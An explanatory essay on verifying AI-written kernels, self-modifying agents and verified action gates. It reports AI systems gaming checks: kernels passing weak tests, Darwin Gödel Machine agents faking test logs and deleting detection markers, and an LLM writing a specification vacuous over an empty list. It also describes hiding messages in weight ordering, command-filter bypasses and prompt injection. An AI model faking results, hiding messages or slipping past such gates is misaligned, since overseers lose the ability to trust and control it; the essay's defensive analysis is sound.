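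The average speedup for GPT-5.5, the best of the seven LLMs, fell from 1.43 times under the standard rules to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Wrong kernels caused only a small part of this fall. Zhang and colleagues had also switched on a PyTorch setting that multiplies matrices faster at slightly lower precision, which made PyTorch harder to beat. On problems that combine several operations, this setting alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88 times, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 times.

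After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each checked the code of all 453, and both flagged six as suspected cheats. Zhang and colleagues reviewed these six by hand. They confirmed four and cleared two, which had only fixed the array sizes in advance, a standard practice in GPU programming.

The four cheats relied on features that all the test inputs shared. In one case, the output was an average over about a billion random numbers, which hid that the kernel had paired the wrong numbers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompts for these four problems, the LLMs wrote new kernels without the faults.

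More than four wrong kernels probably remained. Claude alone flagged another eight, which used incorrect algebra but gave results close enough to the right answers to pass. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for mishandling unusual inputs such as the error value "not a number".

Zhang and colleagues also dropped three problems whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had written kernels for them that returned zeros directly and ran up to 235 times as fast as PyTorch. The fault was in the specification, because those kernels were equivalent to the reference program and neither a better test nor a proof would have rejected them.

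### Testing the tests

The selection example assumed that 1% of wrong programs pass. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate this figure for a real set of tests using mutation analysis. They planted known faults in working kernels, using 124 rules for altering the code, and counted how many the tests caught. They also used the results to design new sets of tests, which caught faults that they had not used in the design.

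The estimate may still be too optimistic for an AI system that searches for faster code and uses the tests to decide what to keep. Du and colleagues chose their faults in advance, but such a search keeps any fault in the faster code that the tests miss.

Correct kernels can round differently, so anyone writing a kernel test also has to choose how much difference to allow. Veit (2026) argues in *Kernel Contracts* that people rarely write down what a kernel should compute, so there is often no agreed basis for that choice. For example, an "FP8" kernel works with 8-bit numbers, but the name doesn't specify the precision of its intermediate sums. Veit lists four reasonable interpretations whose results differ by about 1% or more. A test with a tolerance of 0.001% would reject three of the four.

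Veit proposes a written contract for each kernel that states the permitted inputs, the reference calculation, the tolerance and how to measure it. The tolerance should come from the number format and the needs of the application. A tolerance copied from the measured error of an existing kernel would only show whether the new kernel is as accurate as that one. Veit also requires a known bad kernel that passes basic tests but breaks the contract, to show that the contract's test can distinguish good kernels from bad ones.

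A looser tolerance gives the proposer more room for error, which it will use when searching for speed. The most common cheat in Lin and colleagues' count was computing with too little precision. But a stricter tolerance can also distort the results. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup on them rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times. The average rose even though the kernels were the same, because the stricter test mostly removed problems with long sums, where rounding errors build up and GPT-5.5's kernels were slow.

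### Why CompoundingKernel relied on tests

Qu and colleagues, at Amazon, ran more than a thousand AI agents at once to write kernels for SOL-ExecBench. On 11 November 2026, their kernels led three of its public leaderboards. Before the run, they had considered formal tools for proving such kernels correct, but ruled them out. The benchmark uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which can copy data and multiply matrices while the rest of the program runs. None of the tools modelled these background operations, and the best candidate covered only about 16% of the problems. Reading the code wasn't realistic either, since the median kernel was about 7,000 lines long.

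They therefore describe correctness as "tested, not proved". Every candidate had to match the reference program on all of the benchmark's test cases. A kernel that became the fastest so far on its problem also went through a robustness check, which used extreme values and array sizes that aren't in the benchmark. Once this check ran automatically, only 2.6% of all candidates went through it, but they included 94.9% of the new fastest kernels. Of those, 1.8% failed. This approach addresses the selection problem with little extra testing, because a wrong kernel does little harm unless somebody picks it.

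On one problem, the leading kernel ran 5.73 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline but failed on some of the extra array sizes, because its rounding error grew with the length of its sums. A corrected version ran 4.17 times as fast as the baseline. The agents kept working from that version and eventually reached 15.20 times the baseline's speed.

The software that runs the tests is part of the trusted base, and it can have bugs. For a while, Qu and colleagues' scoring program accepted kernels that had run on fewer test cases than required. When the team found the fault, they demoted the affected kernels, and the best results on some problems got worse.

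### Asking a model to judge

Sometimes running the tests is too slow or too difficult, as with a patch to a large software project. An AI system can instead read the code and give an opinion. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) studies whether an AI agent can tell, without running any code, that two patches for the same problem would produce the same test outcomes. Having the same test outcomes is a weaker standard than equivalence, since the patches may still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover.

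The paper's method, semi-formal reasoning, requires the agent to justify its claims about what the code does. In one example, a model examined two patches to Django, a Python web framework. With ordinary reasoning, it assumed that a call to `format()` meant Python's built-in function. With semi-formal reasoning, it traced the call and found that the file defines its own `format()`, which works differently and makes one of the patches crash.

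Semi-formal reasoning has no counterpart to Lean's kernel, so even a careful argument can reach a false verdict if it relies on a plausible but false claim about the code.

In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), AI agents gather evidence about the code, and ordinary software with fixed rules decides whether that evidence justifies a verdict. This stops an agent from approving a patch without enough evidence. But the software doesn't require a formal proof of everything the code does, so its verdict is weaker than one from a proof checker.

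Each round of Freivalds' check uses a new random vector, so the chance of a miss halves every time. Asking a model repeatedly doesn't reduce misses as reliably, because the model may misread a function the same way each time. Using different models helps somewhat, but they can disagree widely. In the KernelBench audit, Claude flagged 14 kernels and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, with only six in common.

A judge that is usually right can also do badly when most candidates are wrong. Suppose a model judges the 1,000 programs from the selection example with 90% accuracy on both correct and incorrect programs. It accepts 90 of the 100 correct programs and 90 of the 900 incorrect ones, so half of the programs it accepts are incorrect.

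## Changes to AI models themselves

An AI system can also propose changes to a neural network, including the one it runs on. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Hidden units* are the ones between the input and the output.

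### Changes that preserve every output

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, enlarge a trained network without changing what it computes, so that engineers can go on training the larger network instead of starting again. They copy a hidden unit with its incoming weights, then divide its outgoing weight between the two copies. Suppose the unit has value h and an outgoing weight of 0.8. The copy has the same incoming weights, so its value is also h. If each copy gets an outgoing weight of 0.4, together they contribute

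0.4h + 0.4h = 0.8h

This holds for every h, so the network's output stays the same on every input.

However, identical copies would receive identical updates in later training, so the extra unit would be wasted. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copied weights, unless the training method already has enough randomness to separate the copies. The noise makes the new network only approximately equal to the old one. An uneven split, such as 0.3 and 0.5, would also separate the copies while keeping the equality exact.

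They can also add a layer that passes every value through unchanged. This works with ReLU because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. This fails with the sigmoid, an older function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, and a second sigmoid turns 0.5 into about 0.62.

*Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) proves that six ways of enlarging a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, leave its output unchanged. The main method is to set the outgoing weights of new parts to zero, so that these parts add nothing to the output. Some expansions need a further correction. A transformer compares pieces of text by multiplying lists of k numbers, called queries and keys, and dividing the result by √k. Lengthening the lists from 64 to 256 numbers raises the divisor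 from 8 to 16, so the engineer has to double the existing key weights. Because each expansion preserves the output exactly, engineers can combine them in any order, as with proved rewrite rules.

Other exact changes keep the network the same size. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that engineers can reorder the hidden units in a layer if each unit keeps its own weights, because the next layer adds up the same terms. With ReLU, they can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones.

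A proposer can also hide a message in the order or scaling of a layer's hidden units, because both can be changed without affecting what the model computes. A layer of 1,000 distinct hidden units has 1,000! possible orders, so the order can carry log₂(1,000!), or about 8,529 bits. Sorting the units by a fixed rule prevents the proposer from using the order, but not the scaling.

Engineers can also merge two adjacent layers if each only multiplies by a matrix, because multiplying by A and then by B is the same as multiplying once by BA. A ReLU between the layers prevents this merge. If the input is −1, multiplying by 2, applying ReLU and multiplying by 3 gives 0, while multiplying by 6 gives −6.

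All these proofs use real numbers, so they don't cover rounding.

### Quantization, fine-tuning and distillation

*Quantization* stores weights or intermediate values with fewer digits, which saves memory and time. If it rounds the weight 0.8 to 0.75, a hidden unit with value 10 contributes 7.5 instead of 8. The two networks compute different things, so no proof of equivalence exists. Engineers can try to bound the difference, but even a small one may matter in an LLM. If the two most likely next words have scores of 5.00 and 4.99, a change of 0.02 can change which one the LLM chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

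An exact change can make the rounding less harmful. One very large value forces a quantizer to use coarse steps for all the values it handles together. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore rotates the lists of numbers that pass between a transformer's layers. Rotating (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (7.07, 7.07), which has no outlier. The next layer's weights absorb the reverse rotation. Rotation also preserves a list's length, so it doesn't disrupt the normalization step between layers, which divides the list by that length. The final output therefore stays the same at full precision. *ConQuR* (2026) optimizes the rotations to suit quantization. The proof covers only the rotation, and the rounding that follows still changes the output.

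*Fine-tuning* continues a network's training on new examples to change its outputs, so a proof that the new network is equivalent to the original would mean the fine-tuning had failed. *Distillation* trains one network, usually a smaller one, to imitate another on a sample of inputs. The imitation may be poor on inputs outside the sample, and the smaller network may be unable to compute the same function.

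### How far equivalence checkers reach

For quantized or distilled networks, a checker can try to prove the weaker statement that the outputs of networks f and g differ by at most ε for every input in a stated region X.

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X

In principle, a checker can always determine whether two ReLU networks are equivalent. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0, and for any fixed combination of these choices, both networks become linear formulas that are easy to compare. But 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Teuber, Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that the problem is coNP-complete. A checker can quickly confirm a given counterexample, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method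 exists.

Practical checkers avoid much of this work by tracking the difference between the networks. Suppose f(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x) and g(x) = 0.79·ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1. Analysing them separately gives a range of 0 to 0.8 for f and 0 to 0.79 for g, which shows only that they differ by at most 0.8. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.01·ReLU(x), which is at most 0.01. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two copies of the same network, where tracking the difference yields exactly 0 while separate analyses build up errors.

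*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to pruned networks, from which engineers have removed weights to save computation. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, the paper's tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general verifier. The paper also proposes a weaker requirement, that the pruned network must choose the same class wherever the original is sufficiently confident. This allows guarantees for large parts of the input space instead of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs.

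These networks are tiny compared with LLMs, which have billions of weights. A standard benchmark, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, has 300 hidden units per network. The prompts that matter for an LLM are also hard to describe as a region of numbers. Current methods are far from being able to prove that a fine-tuned LLM stays close to the original on all reasonable prompts.

Checkers can handle much larger models when the weights stay the same and only the surrounding software changes. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of the same model in different software frameworks. TrainVerify, an earlier tool, checks that splitting an LLM's training across many processors preserves the calculation. Its developers report verifying a training plan for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. This is possible because the checker compares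 the structure of the calculation and doesn't need the weights' values.

### From the Gödel machine to benchmark scores

An AI system that improves itself has to change its behaviour, so equivalence is the wrong standard. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different one in his design for the *Gödel machine*. This program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its environment, along with a utility function that scores outcomes. Part of the program searches systematically for proofs. It replaces its code only after it has proved that

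expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, because further search might find a better rewrite. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, under the same condition.

A Gödel machine's guarantee depends on its axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some helpful rewrites may have no proof. Writing the axioms is an even greater difficulty in practice. To prove that a new version of a coding agent will fix more bugs, for example, someone would need axioms about the bugs that people will report. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine.

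*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with benchmark scores. In it, a coding agent edits its own Python code, including its tools and workflow, but not the weights of its LLM. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one, has it modify its own code and tests the result on programming tasks. New agents that can still edit code join the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a weak agent may have better descendants.

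After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. No Gödel machine has produced comparable results. However, the scores don't prove that any of these changes help on other tasks, and selecting for high scores also favours ways of gaming them.

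The developers observed such gaming when some agents claimed to have run tests and wrote fake logs showing that the tests had passed. The developers then used the system to reduce this behaviour, with a detection function that relied on markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, so the function could no longer detect the fakes.

### SEVerA: contracts that hold for any weights

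Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, allow an AI system to rewrite its program and retrain its models, but they prove in advance that certain rules will always hold. People write these rules as a specification. A planner LLM then writes an agent program in Dafny, and must wrap every call to a model in a *contract*, which states what the call's output must satisfy. The wrapped call works as follows:

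1. The program sends a prompt to the model.
2. Ordinary software checks the output against the contract. If the output passes, the call returns it.
3. If the output fails, the program tells the model which conditions it broke and tries again, up to five attempts in total.
4. If every attempt fails, a *fallback* answers instead. The fallback is a program that uses no AI model, and Dafny has verified that its answers satisfy the contract.

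The proof covers two cases, one where the returned output passed the check and one where it came from the verified fallback. Neither case depends on the model's weights, so the contract holds for any weights, including ones an attacker has chosen. Dafny can then assume the contract when it verifies the rest of the agent program.

In one experiment, the task is to find a formula that fits noisy data. The true formula in one example is √(1.23x) for positive x. The specification requires the answer to be at least x^0.8 for x ≤ 1 and at least √x for x ≥ 1. The planner's program returns a·x^d, where small neural networks supply a and d. Their contracts keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. If a network supplies d = 0.95, the fallback changes it to the nearest permitted value, 0.8.

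For x below 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Multiplying by a can't lower either result because a is at least 1. The specification therefore holds before training begins, and training can set the weights freely. Training arrived at a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula. The verifier had rejected an earlier program of the form a·x + b, with a and b between 0 and 1, because it returns 0 when a and b are both 0.

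The trusted base includes both Dafny and the tool that translates verified Dafny code into Python. It also includes the library functions that the contracts use, whose properties people supply as axioms.

### What SEVerA achieved

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of task. In the first, an agent must add annotations to a Dafny program, without changing the program itself, so that the verifier can prove it correct. Agents have cheated by changing the starting value of a variable to make the proof easier. The fallback returns the program unchanged. In the second, a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline must follow company policy with every tool call. The other two tasks were writing mathematical expressions for word problems and fitting formulas to data.

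The table shows the share of test cases solved in the first three. "Without specification" means that SEVerA searched for a good agent program but did not give the planner the specification or enforce it.

| Task | Best earlier system tested | SEVerA without specification | SEVerA | Cases where the fallback answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation, HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
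| Annotation, DafnyBench | 81.6% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 39.4% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| Word problems | 44.7% | not reported | 66.0% | 2.1% |

SEVerA never broke the specification in any of these tests, as expected from the proof. Without the specification, its agents broke the rules in 5.1% to 25.5% of cases on the first four benchmarks. In formula fitting, SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems and returned nothing for the other two.

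Banerjee and colleagues attribute the higher scores under the extra rules to the specification removing shortcuts, so the planner has to find programs that perform the task. The fallback itself solves few tasks. Telling the model which conditions it broke also helped. Without this feedback, the score on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8%. Some of the test sets were small, though. The airline test had 38 tasks, so the lead of 13.2 percentage points over the earlier system amounts to five tasks.

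Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its accuracy on word problems rose from 53.2% to 66.0%. They didn't need a new proof of the guarantee because the existing one covered the new weights.

### What a contract leaves open

The contract for word problems requires only a well-formed expression, so n + p satisfies it even when the right answer is n·p. About a third of the fine-tuned model's answers were wrong. Fine-tuning could even replace a right answer with a wrong one without breaking the contract. An equivalence proof would rule out such a replacement. The customer-service agents likewise followed company policy in every tool call but failed to resolve nearly half of the requests.

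A SEVerA contract relates one input to one output, so it can't require an agent to treat two customers with the same request alike, which would mean comparing two runs. If the old model treated them alike, an equivalent new model would too. The contracts also don't limit the number of LLM calls or the running time.

But a model that is equivalent to the original also makes all the same mistakes. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that was equivalent to the original would still have solved only 53.2% of the word problems.

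## A fixed menu of actions behind a verified gate

An equivalence proof compares a new program with an old one. When an agent acts through tools, there is usually no earlier version to compare against. If a user asks it to email a customer, many different emails would do, and none has to match an earlier one. People can still list what must not happen, such as the agent writing to anyone outside the company or opening files outside a certain folder. The guarantee is then that no forbidden effect occurs.

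A gate can enforce such a rule by refusing any request that would break it. The kinds of request the gate accepts form the agent's menu.

### A gate with two kinds of request

Suppose an office assistant may read files in the folder `/work` and call the tools on a list, which contains only `add_to_calendar`. The gate looks like this:

```
gate(action):
    if action is Read(path) and path is inside /work:
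        read the file
    else if action is Call(tool, details) and tool is on the list:
        call the tool
    else:
        do nothing
```

The rule is that every effect is either a read inside `/work` or a call to a listed tool. The proof covers the three branches. The first reads a file only after checking the path, the second calls a tool only after checking the list, and the third has no effect. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for making a request, so it holds even if an attacker controls the agent.

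In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this argument into a general theorem. They write the gate in Dafny and represent the AI system as a function with no body. The function's declaration specifies only that it returns an action of the right type, so Dafny has to prove the rule for every action of that type.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two descriptions of the gate, a short, abstract *model* and an *implementation* that includes the working details. In each, a step starts in a state s, takes an action a, produces an event e (such as "read /work/plan.txt") and ends in a new state s′. A refused action produces an event with no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are permitted. Because the policy can refer to the state, it can include limits such as "at most 50 steps".

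The theorem has two assumptions:

- **The model is safe.** Every step of the model satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
- **The implementation refines the model.** They start in matching states. From matching states, whenever the implementation takes a step, the model can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state. If the model's step is permitted, so is the implementation's.

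The conclusion is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … the implementation satisfies

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) for every step i

The proof is by induction. The two states match at the start. Suppose they still match after i steps, and the AI system sends action aᵢ. The implementation takes a step, and by the second assumption the model can take a matching one, so the states also match after i + 1 steps. Repeating this argument builds a run of the model with exactly the actions the AI system chose. By the first assumption, every step of that run is permitted, and by the second, so is every step of the implementation.

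The proof already covers any cleverer sequence of actions that a more capable AI system may choose. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will be useful, because a gate that refuses every request also satisfies it, like Leroy's example of a compiler that reports an error on every program.

### Every effect has to pass through the gate

The theorem covers only effects that the gate produces. To protect the outside world, a deployment also needs *complete mediation*, the condition that every effect passes through the gate. Moon and Varshney call this "effect exclusivity". If the office assistant's code can open a network connection directly, it can send a file to a stranger without making a request, even though the theorem still holds.

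A gate that receives only tool calls is easy to bypass by accident. A tool called `format_report` might also contact a server, but the gate would receive only a request to format a report. *Kairos* (2026) therefore places its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. The isolation leaves no other channel, so every effect passes through the monitor, whether or not the agent declared it. Moon and Varshney likewise recommend running a verified gate inside an operating-system sandbox, which can limit the damage from bugs and bypasses.

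Their trusted base includes the policy, the definitions of "matching", Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the software that turns the LLM's text into an action. It doesn't include the LLM, its prompts or its training.

A small flaw in one of the policy's definitions can let an agent read forbidden files even when the proof is valid. In the version of the theorem that Moon and Varshney print for their test case, a permitted path must start with the name of the permitted folder. If this is a plain comparison of text and the folder is `/work`, then `/work/../home/keys` passes. But `..` means "go up one folder", so the agent could read someone's private keys outside `/work`.

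### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework for building LLM agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of nodes, and the action each node emits determines which node runs next. The interface they verified has four types of action. Their policy permits reads only inside a workspace folder, tool calls only to listed tools, and further steps only up to a fixed limit.

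Writing a specification, a model and a refinement proof by hand takes a lot of expert work, so they had Claude models do it. An LLM that can see the gate's code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, which the code would then satisfy automatically. They therefore hid the code from the LLM while it wrote the safety rules. The resulting files also had to pass three checks:

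- Dafny had to be able to read them.
- Verification had to fail when the pipeline removed the substance of the proof.
- Verification had to fail when an LLM planted a plausible error in the proof.

The pipeline ran four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path between nodes. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then translated the verified gate into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

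Proving properties of a gate this small therefore takes little work. Larger frameworks may have dozens of action types and more complicated rules, and Moon and Varshney leave those to future work.

### A rule that checked an empty list

For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the LLM see the code while it wrote the safety rules. For the document workflow, it wrote a specification that passed every check but left the agent's most important action unchecked.

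The LLM had to fill in a template with a field called `tool_calls` and this rule:

every entry in `tool_calls` is on the list of allowed tools

The document workflow has no such field and instead keeps its own record, `docs_read`, and a list of allowed documents. The LLM detected the mismatch and left `tool_calls` empty throughout. The rule was then true because an empty list has no entry that could break it, and it would have stayed true even if the agent had opened every forbidden document.

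Dafny accepted the proof because it was valid, and the checks that damaged the proof didn't help because they tested a different part of it. When the LLM couldn't see the code, it recorded each opened document in `tool_calls`, so the rule did restrict which documents the agent could open. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every field a safety rule relies on can be filled when the agent runs. This would catch an empty list, but not a missing rule.

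### Adding a shell command

Suppose we add a third kind of request to the office assistant's menu, `RunShell(command)`, which sends a line of text to the computer's command line. The assistant becomes far more useful because the command line can run almost any program. But the proof no longer holds, because the command `cat /home/keys` prints a file outside `/work`.

The proof would go through if the rule allowed shell commands as well as reads inside `/work` and calls to listed tools. Dafny would have one more easy branch to check. But the guarantee would be almost worthless, because the gate would refuse `Read("/home/keys")` and then carry out `RunShell("cat /home/keys")`. The agent could also delete or upload files.

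The gate could instead analyze what each command would do. By Rice's theorem, no gate can do this correctly for every command, so a safe gate will also refuse some harmless ones.

Some products check a command by comparing its text with a list of patterns. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a March 2026 bug in Anthropic's Claude Code. When a line joined several commands with `&&`, the software compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands, so a forbidden command placed after a harmless one went unchecked. Even without such bugs, `python -c "open('denied.txt').read()"` can get past a rule against reading `denied.txt`, because the file access happens inside Python.

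*Tether* (2026) checks what a command does instead of how it is written. It runs the command in a layer that keeps changes away from the real files, records its requests to the operating system and intercepts its network traffic. It then translates the requests and traffic into a few abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and applies a policy verified in Lean. This gives the policy a narrow menu of actions to check, even though the shell accepts arbitrary commands. The translation software is presumably part of the trusted base, because a correct policy doesn't help if it receives the wrong actions.

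A listed tool can be as broad as a shell. If the list includes `run_python`, an agent can use it to read any file without breaking the original two-part rule. A tool can also change after approval. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) deals with updates that keep a tool's name but alter its effects. The gate can require a profile of everything the updated tool might do, and accept the tool for an existing call only if the profile stays within what was approved. The guarantee then depends on the profile being complete.

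### Letting the model only choose

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a much narrower menu. In their *action-selector* design, an LLM translates a user's request into one or more predefined actions and never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot might have three:

- Give the customer a link to their last order.
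- Direct them to the settings page for changing their password.
- Direct them to the settings page for changing their payment details.

This design protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an LLM processes. The LLM never reads files, so a malicious file can't take it over. The user's message may still contain an injection, perhaps copied from a website, but the worst it can do is trigger the wrong action from the menu.

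A verified gate alone blocks effects that aren't permitted, but it doesn't stop the AI system from following malicious instructions. The office assistant with two kinds of request can still read a malicious file in `/work` and do what it says, as long as each effect is permitted. For example, it might fill the calendar with false appointments.

Fixed actions also limit what an agent can reveal. Each choice among the chatbot's three actions carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. If one action let the LLM write a 1,000-character message using a set of 95 letters, digits and symbols, that message could carry about 6,570 bits, enough for 51 encryption keys of 128 bits. A menu's breadth therefore depends on what the agent can put into each request as well as on the number of entries.

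A fixed menu of actions makes an assistant less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that handles requests such as "find all tax-related PDF files and move them to a folder". With a full shell, an LLM could in principle do this, but malicious instructions in any file it read could take control of it, and it might delete files by mistake. With fixed commands, the LLM can't open the files to judge which ones concern tax, so a programmer has to write that search in advance. They conclude that the assistant loses most of the benefit of using an LLM for fuzzy searches, but they don't measure the loss. The chatbot has a similar problem with legitimate requests that its developers didn't foresee.

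### Fixed effects with free computation

Zhou and colleagues keep the menu of effects fixed but let the agent write programs that combine them. Their system, ELBA, uses the programming language Haskell, in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. For example, a program of type `Int` can only calculate a whole number, so if an LLM writes one that also deletes a file, the type checker rejects it before it runs.

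The main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Suppose a user wants the earliest paper on a topic. An agent with an unrestricted code interpreter can sort the search results by year, but it can also write an invented entry to the file. A single tool that fetches an entry and immediately writes it prevents this, but the LLM then has to compare the papers itself, one by one.

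ELBA gives the agent three functions:

```
search(topic)       returns identifiers of papers
fetch(identifier)   returns a Trusted entry from DBLP
append(entry)       writes a Trusted entry to the file
```

Only `fetch` can create a `Trusted` entry, and `append` accepts nothing else. Between these calls, the agent's program can sort, filter and count freely. If it calls Haskell's ordinary function for writing files, the types don't match and ELBA rejects the program.

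Zhou and colleagues prove that any property that Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call AI agents, provided every generated program passes the type checker before it runs. As in Moon and Varshney's theorem, the LLM may produce anything. Generated programs can themselves call agents, up to a depth limit n, so the proof is by induction on n. At depth 0, a call returns nothing. At depth n + 1, the generated program contains only calls of depth n or less, which the proof has already covered.

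For files, ELBA replaces text paths with tokens that grant access to a folder. An agent can narrow a token for `/work` to a file inside that folder but can't create a token for `/home`. When the agent narrows a token, ELBA works out where the path leads and rejects it if it leads outside the folder, as `/work/../home/keys` does.

### How many tasks the rules cost

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on 21 workplace-messaging tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They ran it with and without rules on what an agent may do after reading untrusted data. They also simulated the worst case, in 735 runs per model, by making the agents that read an injection follow the attacker's instructions.

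| Model | Tasks completed without rules (of 21) | Tasks completed with rules (of 21) | Worst-case injections resisted without rules (of 735) | Worst-case injections resisted with rules (of 735) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 425 | 735 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 460 | 735 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 621 | 735 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 540 | 735 |

Across the four models, the rules reduced completed tasks by 42%, from 64 to 37. CaMeL, an earlier system that plans its actions before it reads any data, completed only 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks with its own rules switched on.

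The benefit of the rules depends on how often attacks succeed without them. All four models resisted every injection in AgentDojo's standard attacks even without the rules, so adding them reduced the number of tasks completed without preventing any attacks. The rules would help if an attacker found an injection that works, which Zhou and colleagues consider likely because OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

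Most of this loss comes from the particular rules rather than the type checker, which also ran when the rules were off. Type errors caused only 0.13 retries per run on average, and 7 of 2,688 runs failed after too many such retries. But the experiment didn't include an ordinary tool-calling agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much loss typed programs cause by themselves. Moon and Varshney don't report how many tasks their PocketFlow agents completed.

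In the bibliography example, the restriction had little downside. Over 100 topics, ELBA wrote 925 citations with no invented details. An agent that had a web search tool and wrote the citations itself produced 1,002, of which 19 had a wrong author, year or identifier. The simple tool that fetches and writes an entry in one step would probably have prevented these errors too, but it wouldn't let the agent sort and filter in code.

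### Permitted actions can still be wrong

Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. If an agent is allowed to email customers, a gate can check the address and the length of the message, but not whether "your refund will arrive on Friday" is true, unless somebody gives it the facts and a way to interpret the sentence. ELBA's bibliography agent has the same limit, because an entry can come from DBLP and still be irrelevant to the topic.

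A permitted action may also be unwise. The office assistant can book two meetings at the same time without breaking any rule, but a rule against this would block users who want overlapping appointments. *Kairos* similarly argues that, in security, whether an effect is authorized often depends on the user's intent, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A gate that can only allow or refuse will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

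When a system asks a person to approve risky actions, the proof doesn't cover that person's judgement. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate, with a core verified in Lean, that can require an approval before a tool runs and ensures that the agent uses up the approval. The gate doesn't check whether the reviewer was right to approve the action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

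Actions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent may use only the commands for finding and moving files. A prompt injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A rule that applies to one action at a time can't prevent this without also blocking ordinary uses of those commands, so the gate's decisions have to depend on what the agent has already done or read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, defines a monitor that removes certain tools once an agent has read untrusted data.

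## Rules over sequences of actions and flows of data

Suppose a company lets an agent read customer files to answer questions about orders, and also lets it post news on the company's public website. Each permission is reasonable, but the agent can leak a customer file by reading it and then posting what it read. A gate that checks each request separately allows both steps.

As in the earlier example of files moved to a public network drive, a rule about single actions can't prevent this without also blocking legitimate work, so the gate has to store some information about past actions.

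### A gate with one bit of memory

For this example, the gate only needs to remember whether the agent has read a customer file:

```
            read customer file             post to the web
 ( clean ) --------------------> ( read ) ------------------> ( stopped )

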